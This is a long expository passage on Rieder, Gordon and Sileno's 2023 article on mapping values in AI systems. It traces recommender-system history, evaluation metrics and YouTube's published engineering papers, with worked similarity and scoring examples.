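# Rieder, Gordon and Sileno on Mapping Values in AI Systems

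## The question the article asks and what it means by values

*Mapping Value(s) in AI* (2023), by Bernhard Rieder, Geoff Gordon and Giovanni Sileno, discusses how to study the values at work in AI systems that outsiders cannot inspect. Rieder, Gordon and Sileno ask how a researcher could find out which values a given system already contains and which ones it produces once people use it, whereas much of the writing on AI and ethics is about which values such systems ought to respect. Their running example is the software that picks videos on YouTube. They offer eight methods rather than a finished study of that software. They try out some of the methods on a small scale and only review the others, and they argue that no single method would be enough.

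The three come from different disciplines. Rieder is a media scholar at the University of Amsterdam who works on the history and politics of software, and his earlier book *Engines of Order* is one model for the article's historical part. Gordon is an international lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague with a background in litigation. Sileno is a computer scientist in Amsterdam who trained as an electronic engineer and took a doctorate in AI and law. Their collaboration began with seed money from the University of Amsterdam's Human(e) AI programme. The university's *Interdisciplinary research on AI* (2019) lists "Mapping value(s) in AI" among seven projects funded in the programme's first year.

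Rieder, Gordon and Sileno presented a short conference paper, *Mapping Value(s) in AI: The Case of YouTube*, in October 2020. It already had the three-part scheme of the main article, but with seven methods instead of eight. The main article merged the legal and business analyses, gave the company's own publications a separate heading and added the study of interfaces. A companion article for lawyers, *On mapping values in AI Governance*, came out in 2022. The main article appeared on 15 March 2023 in *Sociologica*, in a symposium that the sociologist Elena Esposito introduced with *Explaining Machines* (2022).

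### Normativity and value(s)

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually from records of past behaviour. Someone who uses a search engine at least types in what she wants, but a recommender mostly has to infer it from logged clicks and viewing times. Rieder, Gordon and Sileno chose this field because such inference requires somebody to decide beforehand what counts as a good guess. The user has little say in that decision and rarely sees it.

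The article's argument relies on two terms. *Normativity* refers to people or groups marking some things as desirable and others as undesirable and, by extension, to the ways a technical system carries or produces those distinctions. *Value(s)*, with the brackets, covers economic value as well as moral and social values. The article deliberately combines economic value with moral and social values because both concern what is desirable and because they are hard to separate in practice. For example, an engineer may read longer viewing time as a sign that the viewer is satisfied, but longer viewing also means more advertising.

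Rieder, Gordon and Sileno argue that normativity reaches further than ethics, starting from the fact that people design AI systems. Designers commit to certain prescriptions when they build a system, and the system carries them out whenever it runs. This matters more with AI than with most tools because the task of most AI systems is to tell things apart, which usually means giving one person or one video preference over another. Many of the decisions behind that preference look harmless at the time.

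The reasons for those decisions also vary. Besides ethical principles, Rieder, Gordon and Sileno list economic models, social theories, legal requirements, technical knowledge and experience from earlier evaluations, all of which help to define and justify a design. An analyst who looks only for moral reasons will find some, perhaps in a published code of conduct, but may miss most of the reasons the system ranks as it does.

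The last step of the argument goes beyond values that come from somebody's reasoning. When a system learns from the behaviour of very many users, some of what it does emerges through use, without anyone having planned it. Rieder, Gordon and Sileno draw here on work by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues on "machine behaviour", which holds that researchers cannot fully understand an algorithm apart from the social environment in which it runs. On this view, the system and its surroundings generate some values together, so people do not simply build values into a neutral object.

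The hard case is scalability, the capacity to keep making good recommendations quickly as the numbers of users and items grow. It is not a basic moral principle, but Rieder and colleagues hold that it may decide which algorithmic technique a project adopts and, through that, who wins and who loses. They explain this link only briefly, but an example can fill it in. Suppose a service has millions of items and a fraction of a second to choose among them. It cannot weigh every item carefully for every user, so its engineers put a fast, rough filter before the careful ranking. An item that the filter drops is never ranked, however well it might have done. If the filter works from past viewing, then even without any policy against newcomers, those with a small audience start at a disadvantage.

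Even granting all this, one can doubt that "value" is the right word. The speed of light also limits how fast a page loads, and it is not a value. Scalability does meet Rieder, Gordon and Sileno's definition, because engineers treat it as desirable and give up other things to get it. The definition fits emergent cases less well. If a recommender drifts towards quarrelsome videos and nobody at the company wanted that, then no person or group has marked those videos as desirable, and the definition taken literally does not cover what happened. To include such cases, Mapping Values in AI Systems has to treat the working system as a "normative agent", in the sense that it acts, and opens or closes possibilities for others, in a directed way.

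### Neighbouring approaches

The article draws on several lines of research without belonging to any one of them. One is *values in design*, a field that began in the early 1990s with work by Helen Nissenbaum and others. It studies concerns such as bias, autonomy and privacy in computer systems and tries to bring them into the design process. Rieder and colleagues share its interest in design choices, but they write for people who study systems from outside and had no part in those choices.

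Explainable AI develops techniques for explaining a model's outputs in terms people can follow. Most must be built into the system, so they depend on the goodwill of the company that owns it. They also focus on the model and leave aside questions such as why an AI system should be used in that setting at all.

*Descriptive ethics* is closer. The philosopher Nora Hämäläinen describes its task as giving a rich and accurate picture of the values and norms people actually live under. Rieder, Gordon and Sileno accept this task but admit that any such picture of a complex technical object will be partial. They also borrow an unusual word from the sociologist Michael Lynch, *ethigraphy*, which means an empirical study of how moral agents act and reason in particular situations. In *Ontography as the Study of Locally Organized Ontologies* (2019), Lynch relates the word to "epistemography", which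 the historian Peter Dear coined for the description of how scientists make and certify knowledge, as opposed to epistemology, which prescribes how they should. Ethigraphy differs from ethics in the same way, though Lynch gives it little more than a parenthesis and a reference to a 2001 newsletter piece.

Malte Ziewitz's research on search engine optimisation consultants, who help websites climb the search rankings, illustrates such a study in practice. As Kozlowska (2021) recounts in *Rethinking Gaming*, Ziewitz did ethnographic research among consultants in Britain and examined their "ethical work". Their trade is morally ambiguous, and Ziewitz treats being ethical as something they have to achieve as they work, not as a set of rules they hold in advance.

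Rieder and colleagues depart from this model in two ways. Ziewitz had consultants to observe, whereas a company like YouTube lets almost nobody in. Rieder and colleagues also want to criticise eventually, as well as describe. Lynch is warier about that. He finds the call to take sides difficult to resist, but recommends describing before committing to a position about what the facts are. The two attitudes are compatible as long as the criticism comes after the description.

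### Can a machine contain values?

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio challenge this way of speaking most directly in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values* (2024). They argue that nobody can embed values in AI, because the word "embedding" misdescribes how values and AI are related. Their stated target is the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who distinguishes values that designers embed in a technology from values that its proper use realises. But their argument bears on anyone who speaks of values in a system.

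Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish two meanings of "AI". In the narrow sense, AI is a *computational artifact*, meaning algorithms, programs, computers and robots. A value is something that people consider important, and social values are abstract, open to interpretation and liable to change. A string of zeros and ones is not the kind of thing that could contain a value. In the wide sense, AI is a *sociotechnical system*, which includes the people who design it, supply its data, use it and live with its results. In this sense, values and AI belong to the same category because both are social, but Johnson and Verdicchio still reject the idea that a value is a fixed thing someone inserts. People attribute values to a system because of what it does to things they care about, and the technology in turn changes what those values mean.

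Their best example is a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of job advertising on a social network. The advertisement, for jobs in science and engineering, was deliberately worded to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. The network auctioned each viewing, and showing the advertisement to young women cost more because sellers of consumer goods especially want to reach them. The bias came from an auction rule combined with what other advertisers were willing to pay, so searching the code for a preference for men would have found nothing.

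Johnson and Verdicchio's other example is Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets. Its designers might say that it embodies the value of defending Israeli lives. If Hamas found a way to get rockets through, such as firing very large salvoes or using rockets with very short flight times, the system's code would still be the same. Johnson and Verdicchio think it would be absurd to say that someone had removed the value from the code, and they conclude that it was never there. They add that people on different sides attribute conflicting values to the same system.

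Rieder and colleagues could agree with much of this. They use "technical system" to mean the whole arrangement of data, models, interface, evaluation procedures and organisation, and they say that such systems form a continuum with their social context. This is the same as Johnson and Verdicchio's wide concept. Rieder and colleagues also deny that values are fixed inputs, and they would have no trouble with the advertising case, which is close to a textbook example of behaviour that emerges when people use a system.

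The article's abstract ends with the many ways in which norms and values "are embedded in technical systems", and its last layer of methods assumes that normativity takes material form in the artifact, where a researcher may hope to read it. Johnson and Verdicchio hold that values remain in human beings. If they are right, a researcher who infers a preference from YouTube's recommendations is making one attribution among several, and advertisers, video makers and regulators may each make a different one. Rieder, Gordon and Sileno come near this problem when they note that radical videos among the recommendations could reflect the company's ideology, or merely a hands-off policy combined with the appeal of divisive material. They call the question of whose values are at work exceedingly difficult, and propose to study the recommender itself as the agent without untangling that question. On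 Johnson and Verdicchio's view, Rieder, Gordon and Sileno would still have to explain why their attribution deserves more credit than the others.

Rieder, Gordon and Sileno do not make this reply, but the argument from zeros and ones may prove too much, since the same reasoning would imply that a statute book contains ink and no laws. We say that it contains laws because people have settled ways of reading it. A system's stable tendency to rank one sort of video above another is likewise a fact that observers can check, whatever they call it. Johnson and Verdicchio concede part of this. They allow that artifacts have characteristics that give people reasons to attribute values to them, and that engineers may agree to treat a line of code as the instance of a value. Their practical fear is that talk of embedding makes people think better code will solve the problem, but nothing in Rieder,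 Gordon and Sileno's article encourages that hope. The objection therefore does little to undermine the study of engineering traditions or business conditions, where there are people who hold the values in question, but it is a more serious problem for inferring values from behaviour, which requires an account of who is doing the valuing.

### Encircling

To study values that are scattered across code, people, contracts and users, most of which the company keeps out of sight, Rieder, Gordon and Sileno borrow an approach called "encircling" from security studies, where secrecy is normal. They credit it to Marieke de Goede and colleagues (2019), the editors of a handbook on fieldwork in secretive settings. The handbook's introduction, *Navigating secrecy in security research* (Bosma, de Goede and Pallister-Wilkins, 2020), defines it as a "lateral, multipronged, creative, iterative approaching"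 of secret sites, confidential material and classified practices. The researcher approaches the object repeatedly from many sides, without making the project depend on reaching the object's core.

Bosma and colleagues are sceptical that the truth lies in what is kept secret. In 2006 the New York Times revealed that the US Treasury was searching records of international bank transfers for terrorist networks. The European Central Bank and a growing number of other insiders already knew. The report did not explain how the analysis worked or what it could lead to. The public saw no concrete cases for another five years, and even those were cryptic. Meanwhile, the dispute over secrecy had partly displaced discussion of whether the programme was legitimate or effective.

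Rieder and colleagues take the same view of source code. They write that even with access to the code and the trained models, much would remain to be explained, above all the reasons behind design decisions, the procedures for evaluating the system and the behaviour that emerges in use. A line of code may instruct a model to maximise viewing time without recording who argued for that target, what the alternatives were, or which test led the company to keep it.

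Secrecy is also evidence. A company that talks about some parts of its system and keeps quiet about others has made a choice, and that choice affects how users, researchers and regulators can deal with it. "Mapping Values in AI Systems" gives the example of a help page that explained the main parameters of YouTube's recommendations until YouTube took it down in 2015. The removal shows that the information had become sensitive, or at least no longer worth publishing, but it doesn't show why. A firm may be worried about competitors, people who game the rankings, or legal risk. Silence is therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate next than for settling a question, and Bosma and colleagues warn that what professionals find sensitive is not always what matters most for the research.

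Rieder, Gordon and Sileno acknowledge that a video platform differs from a secret prison, and so do their methods for studying it. Security researchers still rely heavily on interviews and observation, while Rieder, Gordon and Sileno favour methods that need no cooperation from anyone inside the company. One model they admire is the four-year investigation of Spotify by Maria Eriksson and colleagues, who met considerable resistance from the firm and responded by setting up their own record label and intercepting network traffic.

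The method is so open that it has no rule for where to stop, a weakness that Rieder, Gordon and Sileno recognise. They borrow from the actor-network view, which attributes agency to things as well as people. On this view, almost everything that people or things do involves making values, so the inquiry could continue indefinitely. They reply that the researcher sets the limits step by step, as the case becomes clearer. Encircling reduces the uncertainty by drawing a boundary around the object, "without claiming to define the exact center". They draw the boundary first around recommender systems as a technical field and then around YouTube, and they leave out the system's social effects to concentrate on what goes into it.

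This is honest, but it answers only half of the objection. With a boundary, the researcher knows what is relevant but not when she has seen enough of it. Two teams could encircle the same platform, stop at different points and report different values, and the method offers no way to tell which of them stopped too soon. Ethnographers face a similar difficulty, and often continue until new material no longer changes their understanding. The article does not propose such a test, and a platform that changes constantly might never meet it. Rieder, Gordon and Sileno do concede that their programme is "wildly eclectic" and too large for one study, and they call encircling a "best bad option".

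Rieder, Gordon and Sileno do not expect every project to use all eight methods. The methods fall into three layers, which cover what engineers bring from their field, the circumstances of one company, and the system as its users experience it.

| Layer | Method | What the researcher examines |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient technical knowledge | Critical reconstruction | Key publications in the history of the field |
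| | Discourse analysis | Current handbooks, papers and debates |
| | Technical experimentation | Open-source recommender software and public datasets |
| Local design conditions | Ethnographic investigation | Working practices inside companies |
| | First-party documentation and "algorithmic gossip" | Company papers and statements; what video makers and consultants tell one another |
| | Business practices and legal context | Sources of revenue, incentives and the law |
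| Materialized values | Interface analysis | What the screen invites, permits or leaves out |
| | Data-driven observation | Recommendations collected from the running system |

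## How a technical field's methods carry values

The engineers who build YouTube's recommender learned their trade before they joined the company, from textbooks, papers and free software that its competitors also use. Rieder and colleagues use the term *ambient technical knowledge* for the concepts, techniques, code and evaluation habits that engineers bring from their field. Most of this knowledge is public, unlike the recommender itself. Philip Agre, an AI researcher who became a social theorist, wrote that computer science has "cultural forms", such as habits of thought and ways of framing a question, and that practitioners are not always fully aware of them. An outsider who studies these forms picks up some technical knowledge and learns what the alternatives were, so she can notice what a company left out.

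### Algorithmic techniques

In *Engines of Order*, the model for this layer, Rieder (2020) traces several methods of ordering information to their origins, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. He calls such methods *algorithmic techniques*, meaning general strategies for solving a type of problem with a computer. His example is sorting, from Donald Knuth's classic textbook. One can sort a list by inserting each item in its place, as many bridge players do with their cards, or by swapping items that are out of order until none remain. Swapping is a technique, and Quicksort is one of four algorithms in Knuth's book that rely on it. Each program that uses Quicksort adapts it further to a particular purpose.

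Rieder studies techniques because they are more specific than "the algorithm" in general and easier to examine than single products. A definition of "the algorithm", such as a finite sequence of steps for solving a type of problem, fits a spam filter and a search engine equally well, so it can't distinguish them. Single products are hard to study because companies hide them and change them. Even where the code is open, Rieder doubts that most humanities scholars could understand any but the most trivial pieces, and knowing how to read code is little help if the program depends on probability theory. Techniques, however, are described in detail in papers and textbooks. For example, anyone can study PageRank, the technique that made Google famous, even though nobody outside the company can write down its full ranking formula.

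Techniques also affect what developers think of building. Rieder argues that, storage and speed aside, the first computer could have run GroupLens, a recommender from 1994, but nobody had thought of programming it. Developers today can download a recommender. Rieder calls a technique "frozen" once somebody has packaged it in this way. PHP, a programming language for websites, has ready-made sorting functions, most of which use Quicksort. A programmer can still write another method, but the ready-made one takes no effort. Few people will care which method sorts a list, but a ready-made rule for deciding which two users are alike affects what each of them sees.

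### The Bayes classifier and "interested" learning

Rieder uses the *Bayes classifier* to show how a technique can carry values. The classifier sorts items into categories by adding up many weak clues. It uses Bayes's theorem, a rule for calculating how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence. Rieder illustrates the theorem with a person seen from behind who has long hair. If half the population are women, and 75 per cent of women and 15 per cent of men have long hair, the probability that the person is a woman is (0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5), or about 0.83.

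M. E. Maron, a physicist turned philosopher, applied this reasoning to documents in 1961, when he wanted a computer to sort 405 scientific abstracts by subject. People first assigned some of the abstracts to categories by hand. The program counted the words in these examples and dropped the very common ones, the very rare ones and those spread evenly over all the categories. For each of the 90 remaining words, it calculated how strongly the word indicated each category. It could then classify a new abstract by combining the evidence from its words. The method ignores word order and unrealistically treats words as independent of one another, but it often works surprisingly well. Many spam filters use the same principle.

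Rieder uses "interested" to mean that such a program reads its data with a purpose. Suppose an office worker and a shopkeeper each get as much spam as wanted mail. The word "discount" appears in eight of ten messages that the office worker marks as spam and in one of ten that she keeps, so a new message with that word has a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89, of being spam. The shopkeeper wants to hear from his suppliers, and the word appears in two of ten messages he marks as spam and six of ten he keeps, so for him the probability is 0.25. The technique and the word are the same, but the results differ because the two people want different things from their mail.

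Rieder's own example has higher stakes, with a payday lender using Facebook profiles to judge applicants. Earlier customers' repayments and defaults provide labels for their profiles. Any detail of a profile can then become a sign of creditworthiness, without anyone needing a theory of why. "Interested" is therefore a stronger word than "biased", because a bias is a flaw in something meant to find the truth, whereas this whole procedure exists to serve the lender's goal. Rieder concludes that norms enter mainly through the definition of the desired outcome.

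Rieder's history also contains a case that does not quite fit, because a preference for popular documents came in through a convenient estimate and not through the goal. In 1960 Maron and J. L. Kuhns proposed to rank documents by multiplying two numbers, one for how well a document matched the query and one for how often people had used it. The goal was only to find relevant documents. But a frequently used document moves up the list, where more people see and use it, which moves it up further. Rieder himself points out this cumulative advantage. An analyst who looked only at the stated objective would miss it.

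Rieder says that techniques are not enough to make sense of actual systems. Rieder, Gordon and Sileno try to fill this gap by also studying the company, the law and the running system. A company decides what to optimise and has to earn money. Rules on data collection may prevent engineers from using a signal they want. Users behave in ways that nobody planned for. The historical study of techniques, which filled a whole book, is now one of eight methods.

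### Critical reconstruction: from Grundy to GroupLens

*Critical reconstruction*, a term from Agre, means identifying the fundamental ideas and methods of a technical field and interpreting them so that people in the humanities and social sciences can discuss them with engineers. Rieder and colleagues apply this method to recommendation by reading a few early papers as historical documents rather than as steps towards the present state of the art.

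Rieder, Gordon and Sileno begin with Grundy, a program by the computer scientist Elaine Rich that recommended novels. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes how it profiled readers from very little information. Readers described themselves, and the program used stereotypes, such as "intellectual" or "feminist", to fill in the rest. Each profile listed traits such as interests, politics and tolerance of violence, some with numbers attached. People had described the books by hand in the same terms. Grundy suggested the books that overlapped most with a reader's profile and adjusted the profile according to her response.

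In *Users are individuals*, Rich (1983) argues that a program should do this work instead of the user. She cites psychological research showing that people are unreliable sources of information about themselves, and adds that they do not want to answer a lot of questions before they can start. The program should therefore make "good guesses", track how likely each one is to be right, and revise them. Rich wanted to help people who would be badly served by a system designed for an average user. But her argument moves authority from the user to the program, because it gives more weight to what people do than to what they say about themselves.

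Rieder and colleagues quote Elaine Rich's remark that one of the simplest ways to learn about a user is to look at how he uses the system. They connect it with Grundy and with later recommenders that rely on behaviour. In Rich's paper, however, the remark introduces a passage about commands. Someone who starts with advanced commands is probably an expert, and someone who rephrases a request probably did not get what he wanted. These inferences are more modest than inferring a person's tastes from behaviour. The passage supports the point that observation can replace questions, but the way it is quoted also shows how easily a historian can read present-day ideas into an old text.

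Jussi Karlgren's *An Algebra for Recommendations* (1990) raises a similar difficulty. Rieder and colleagues report that Karlgren proposed a system with many users that would grade documents by behaviour, such as the number of visits or the time people spent on them. This looks much like current practice, but they also say the paper received relatively little attention. The paper shows that the idea was available in 1990, but it is weak evidence that later engineers got it from Karlgren.

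GroupLens had a much clearer influence. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) describes a system for netnews, the discussion groups of the early internet, which produced far more articles than anyone could read. Readers rated the articles they read, and the system predicted how much each reader would like the others. It used the rule of thumb that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. This is *collaborative filtering*, which recommends to one user what similar users liked without looking at the content of the items. GroupLens therefore did not need the descriptions that somebody had to write for every book in Grundy.

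Rieder and colleagues argue that recommendation without content analysis comes to resemble a market, in which users' actions determine what an item is worth. They think this partly explains why recommenders have such trouble with misinformation and extremism, since a system that doesn't analyse content cannot recognise either. They also find an "inertial" view of people in the assumption that past agreement predicts future agreement. A reader who wants to change her habits would have to go against her own recorded behaviour.

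Rieder, Gordon and Sileno go a little too far in describing GroupLens as purely behavioural. Resnick and colleagues collected deliberate ratings, so a reader could finish an article and still give it a bad mark, a judgement that a click cannot record. Dropping descriptions of content and replacing opinions with traces of behaviour were separate changes, and a recommender could make one without the other. The distinction matters when tracing a present-day system back to 1994, because GroupLens explains the first change much better than the second.

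The way engineers justify a technique is also evidence of the values it carries. In their 1997 introduction to a special journal issue on recommender systems, Paul Resnick and Hal Varian, later Google's chief economist, presented the technique as an aid to the "natural social process" of asking other people for advice. Rieder and colleagues note that the technique itself consists of similarity calculations. One can add that someone who asks a friend about a film knows whose advice she is getting and can allow for that friend's taste, which is harder with anonymous users the system has matched to her. The same introduction discussed business models and the advantage of having the most users, so commercial reasoning was part of the field's public discussion early on.

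### Discourse analysis: what counts as success

Discourse analysis examines how a group uses language to define its problems and to decide which arguments count. Rieder and colleagues apply it to current publications and focus on evaluation, because researchers who compare recommenders have to say what makes one better than another. Their main example is a chapter by Asela Gunawardana and Guy Shani in the 2015 edition of the *Recommender Systems Handbook*, which names 14 properties that designers might aim for. Seven describe the suggestions: how accurately they predict a user's response, how much of the catalogue they cover, and how new, surprising, varied, useful and risky they are. Three concern users: their preference for one system over another, their trust in it, and their privacy. The other four describe the system: its confidence in its predictions, its robustness, its adaptability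 and its scalability.

The list puts privacy and trust beside scalability, as if all of them were settings to adjust. This is useful in practice because a designer can discuss how much accuracy to give up for more diversity and then test the result. It also limits the discussion to what somebody can measure. "Accuracy" in this field means correctly predicting how a user will respond, so a recommender can be highly accurate while suggesting videos full of errors. No item on the list refers to the truth of the content or to fair treatment of its creators.

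In a 2016 paper that Rieder and colleagues discuss, Dietmar Jannach and Gediminas Adomavicius ask what a recommendation is for, and distinguish its value for the consumer from its value for the provider. One purpose they consider is helping users understand the range of items on offer. The distinction makes it possible to ask who gains when a measure improves, which viewing time alone cannot show.

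The anthropologist Nick Seaver describes a change in how researchers evaluate recommender systems. They used to judge a system mainly by how well it predicted what people would do or how they would rate an item. Later they came to rely mostly on what Seaver calls *captivation metrics*, which record whether users stay, return and remain active. A retention metric counts a user's departure after two minutes as a loss, even if she left satisfied and the system's prediction was right. Rieder and colleagues connect this change with the economist Paul Samuelson's idea of *revealed preference*, that people show what they want by what they choose. Rieder explains that this idea appeals to companies because, if behaviour simply is preference, then increasing the time people spend on a site gives them what they want, and the interests of user and company can no longer conflict.

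More recent publications also discuss bias, transparency and explanation. Rieder and colleagues welcome this but consider it only the most visible part of the field's normative reasoning, and they say they cannot tell how much this discussion affects everyday practice. The same doubt applies to their own sources, because academic papers record how researchers justify their work to one another, and an engineer with a deadline may reason quite differently. They suggest also looking at developer websites and going to local meetups, which would help, but their short analysis covers only academic literature.

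### Technical experimentation

Rieder and colleagues propose experiments with open software, because reading about a method does not show how it behaves on data. One candidate is LensKit, a free toolkit that, according to Rieder, grew directly out of GroupLens. It offers standard datasets, common algorithms and the usual evaluation measures, so a researcher can change one element at a time and see what happens. Facebook has also published its own recommendation model, DLRM. Developers learn from such packages and often start from them, although neither is an exact copy of a system in commercial use.

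Rieder and colleagues describe this method without carrying it out. A very small version fits on a page. The following example is an invented illustration and does not come from their article. Three people have watched some of four videos, for these numbers of minutes:

| | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Video 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Cem | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

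The recommender finds the person most similar to Ana and shows her the videos that person watched and she did not. It measures similarity with the *cosine*, a common choice in collaborative filtering. To calculate it, the recommender multiplies the two people's numbers for each video, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both lists. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If none of the numbers are negative, the result ranges from 0 for people with nothing in common to 1 for people with the same pattern.

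Suppose first that the system records only clicks, so any viewing counts as 1. Ana becomes (1, 1, 0, 0), Ben (1, 1, 1, 0) and Cem (0, 1, 0, 1). Ana and Ben share two videos, which gives 2 / (√2 × √3), or 0.82. Ana and Cem share one, which gives 1 / (√2 × √2), or 0.50. Ben is the nearest neighbour, so the system recommends video 3 to Ana.

If the system records minutes, the similarity between Ana and Ben is (1 × 9 + 9 × 1) / (√82 × √163), or 0.16. The similarity between Ana and Cem is (9 × 9) / (√82 × √162), or 0.70. Cem is now the nearest neighbour, so Ana gets video 4.

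The technique, the users and what they did stayed the same, so the choice of signal determined what counted as a good recommendation and which video maker gained a viewer. Switching to the Pearson correlation, another common measure of similarity, would not have had this effect. With that formula, the system still picks Ben when it counts clicks (0.58 against 0) and Cem when it counts minutes (0.53 against −0.46).

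Minutes are not necessarily the better signal. Ana may have stopped video 1 almost at once because it answered her question in the first minute, and she may have left video 2 running while she cooked. The example is also a problem for revealed preference. Somebody has to decide what to record before the data can show any preference, and that decision determines whether Ana's behaviour "reveals" a likeness to Ben or to Cem. The example has three users and numbers chosen to produce a reversal, so it proves only that the signal can matter this much. A researcher could use LensKit and a real dataset to test how often it does.

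### From a field's assumptions to a product's values

A technique can serve different ends, so a field's literature does not establish how a particular system works. Even if a researcher shows that the literature treats viewing as a sign of satisfaction, a recommender built by people who read that literature may not do the same. Tapestry, an early system from Xerox's research centre PARC, used collaborative filtering. *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* explains that a user could set up a filter that sent her a document once a certain colleague had replied to it or added a note. GroupLens also drew on other readers' reactions, but it used a calculation to decide whose judgement to trust, whereas Tapestry left that decision to the user.

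A system's technique does not determine what the system optimises. Rieder observes that Facebook could train the software behind its News Feed on any criterion it could come up with. In 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of asking panels of users which posts they found most meaningful. Rieder imagines using their answers to train a classifier, which would then apply that judgement to everyone else. Someone who knew only the technique could not tell this system from one that maximised clicks on advertisements.

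This layer therefore provides questions to ask about a system rather than findings about it. Which signals does the system record, and does a bad rating count for as much as a long visit? Who supplied the examples of a good result? Which of the 14 properties does the company measure, and does anyone check whether users are later glad they stayed? The answers must come from the company's documents, its business and the behaviour of its product, which the other two layers cover.

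This does not make techniques neutral, a word Rieder rejects as too simple. Some inferences are safer than others. A researcher who finds that a company uses only collaborative filtering does not know what the company values, but she knows that its recommender works without any description of what the videos contain. If the company later wants to recommend fewer videos of a certain kind, it will have to get such descriptions by employing people to judge videos or by training a classifier on their judgements.

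## What the method shows about YouTube

The article's other two layers concern YouTube itself. Rieder and colleagues cover them only in short sketches, which they call "analytical stubs". For *local design conditions* they look at the company, and for *materialized values* they look at its product in use.

### What YouTube's engineers have published

Spending time with engineers is the most direct way to learn why they designed a system as they did. Nick Seaver did this at a smaller recommender company, where he interviewed about 40 people and found that nobody fully understood how the system worked. YouTube is unlikely to give a researcher that kind of access, so Rieder and colleagues use three papers that its engineers published in 2010, 2016 and 2019.

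Davidson, Liebald and colleagues (2010), in *The YouTube video recommendation system*, described the whole product, including what users saw on screen. They mentioned diversity and privacy, and wanted users to understand why the system had recommended a video. Rieder and colleagues report that all three concerns disappear from the later papers.

Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described a system with two stages. *Candidate generation* cuts millions of videos down to a few hundred, using relatively little information about each. *Ranking* then orders those few hundred, using much more information. The engineers came to prefer watch time to click-through rate, the share of people who click on a video when they see it in a list. Click-through rate rewards "clickbait", videos whose titles and pictures promise more than the videos deliver.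 The engineers also prioritized freshness. The system now calculated recommendations whenever someone loaded a page, so it could pick up a new video quickly and help it go viral.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) covers only the ranking stage. It divides the behaviour the system tries to predict into engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. The system predicts each kind of behaviour separately, then combines the predictions into one score by "weighted multiplication", using weights the engineers set by hand.

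YouTube's engineers do not publish the weights that set how much each prediction counts, but an invented example shows how these can change the ranking. Suppose the system expects a user to watch video A for ten minutes, with a 2 per cent chance of a like, and video B for five minutes, with a 6 per cent chance. If both predictions count equally, A scores 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 and B scores 5 × 0.06 = 0.3, so B comes first. If the minutes are squared to give them more weight, A scores 100 × 0.02 = 2 and B scores 25 × 0.06 = 1.5, so A comes first, even though the user and the videos are the same. Somebody at YouTube has to decide how much viewing time counts relative to likes, which is a value judgement in Rieder and colleagues' sense.

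The 2019 paper supports much of Rieder and colleagues' reading but corrects it in places. It does discuss diversity. Zhao and colleagues explain that a system could make its suggestions more diverse by comparing candidates with one another, but they chose to score each video separately because comparisons need more computing when the system is in use. As a result, two nearly identical videos can both rank near the top, since the first doesn't lower the second's score. This passage is better evidence for Rieder and colleagues' argument about scalability than leaving diversity out would have been, because the engineers say what they gave up and why.

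Rieder and colleagues also credit the engineers with reducing "representation bias", meaning that heavily recommended videos collect more views and therefore more recommendations. Zhao and colleagues write of "selection bias", and they tested a narrower correction. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, so a click depends partly on the video's position. A small additional network learns the effect of position during training, and the system leaves that effect out when it ranks videos for users. The engineers hoped to weaken the feedback loop, but they report a 0.24 per cent rise in engagement. They do not report whether less popular videos gained any viewers.

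The split between engagement and satisfaction is harder to interpret. Rieder and colleagues read it as an indirect admission that the interests of users and provider diverge. The engineers say they worry that a click is a poor sign of what a user finds useful, since people click on videos and then dislike them. They don't discuss revenue. In their largest live test, the new model raised the engagement measure by 0.45 per cent and the satisfaction measure, which came from user surveys, by 3.07 per cent, so YouTube did not have to choose between the two in that test. It may have to choose in other cases, and the engineers call their objectives "sometimes conflicting".

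The 2019 system also doesn't fit easily into the tradition of collaborative filtering, where Rieder and colleagues largely place it. One of its methods finds candidate videos that match the topic of the one being watched, and the ranking stage uses titles, thumbnails, audio and the content of the videos. It still learns to predict behaviour, so users' reactions continue to define a good recommendation. But a lack of content analysis can no longer explain why YouTube has trouble with extremist videos.

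The topics the papers leave out are weaker evidence than the reasons they state. A paper about a whole product has more reason to mention privacy than a paper about one stage of it, and Rieder and colleagues note that the papers narrow in scope. The 2019 paper lists users' demographics, location and device among its inputs without discussing privacy, which may reflect the company's priorities or only the conventions of a technical conference. Rieder and colleagues also write that YouTube fell silent about its main parameters after removing a help page in 2015. Any such silence had ended by 2021, when YouTube published a post in which one of the recommender's builders set out to explain how it worked and how it had changed.

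### Creators, advertisers and the law

People who make videos for a living have their own reasons to study YouTube's recommender, and Sophie Bishop calls the way they share and test ideas about it *algorithmic gossip*. Rieder and colleagues treat this gossip as a source. Creators can compare what happens to many uploads over several years, which few academics can do. The YouTube vloggers in Bishop's study perceived a clear preference for beauty videos. But if enough creators switch to beauty videos because they think the system favours those videos, the site will fill with them whether or not the creators were right. The gossip is therefore good evidence of what creators perceive, and a reason to test whether the preference exists. Rieder and colleagues describe the preference as a perception in their body text, but their conclusion says that Bishop "identified" it.

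YouTube earned about $15 billion from advertising in 2019, Google disclosed the following year, when it first reported the site's revenue separately. In 2018 YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, attributed more than 70 per cent of viewing time to recommendations. Since longer viewing means more advertising, the recommender matters a great deal to YouTube's revenue.

Advertisers can also push the other way. During a series of scandals known as the "Adpocalypse", companies withdrew their advertising from YouTube, which then changed its rules and technology. Rieder and colleagues call the more refined measures of success and the greater willingness to make editorial decisions "direct reactions" to this pressure. That is plausible for the editorial decisions, but the engineers attribute the new measures to the poor quality of clicks as evidence, and Rieder and colleagues cite nothing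 that shows which reason mattered more.

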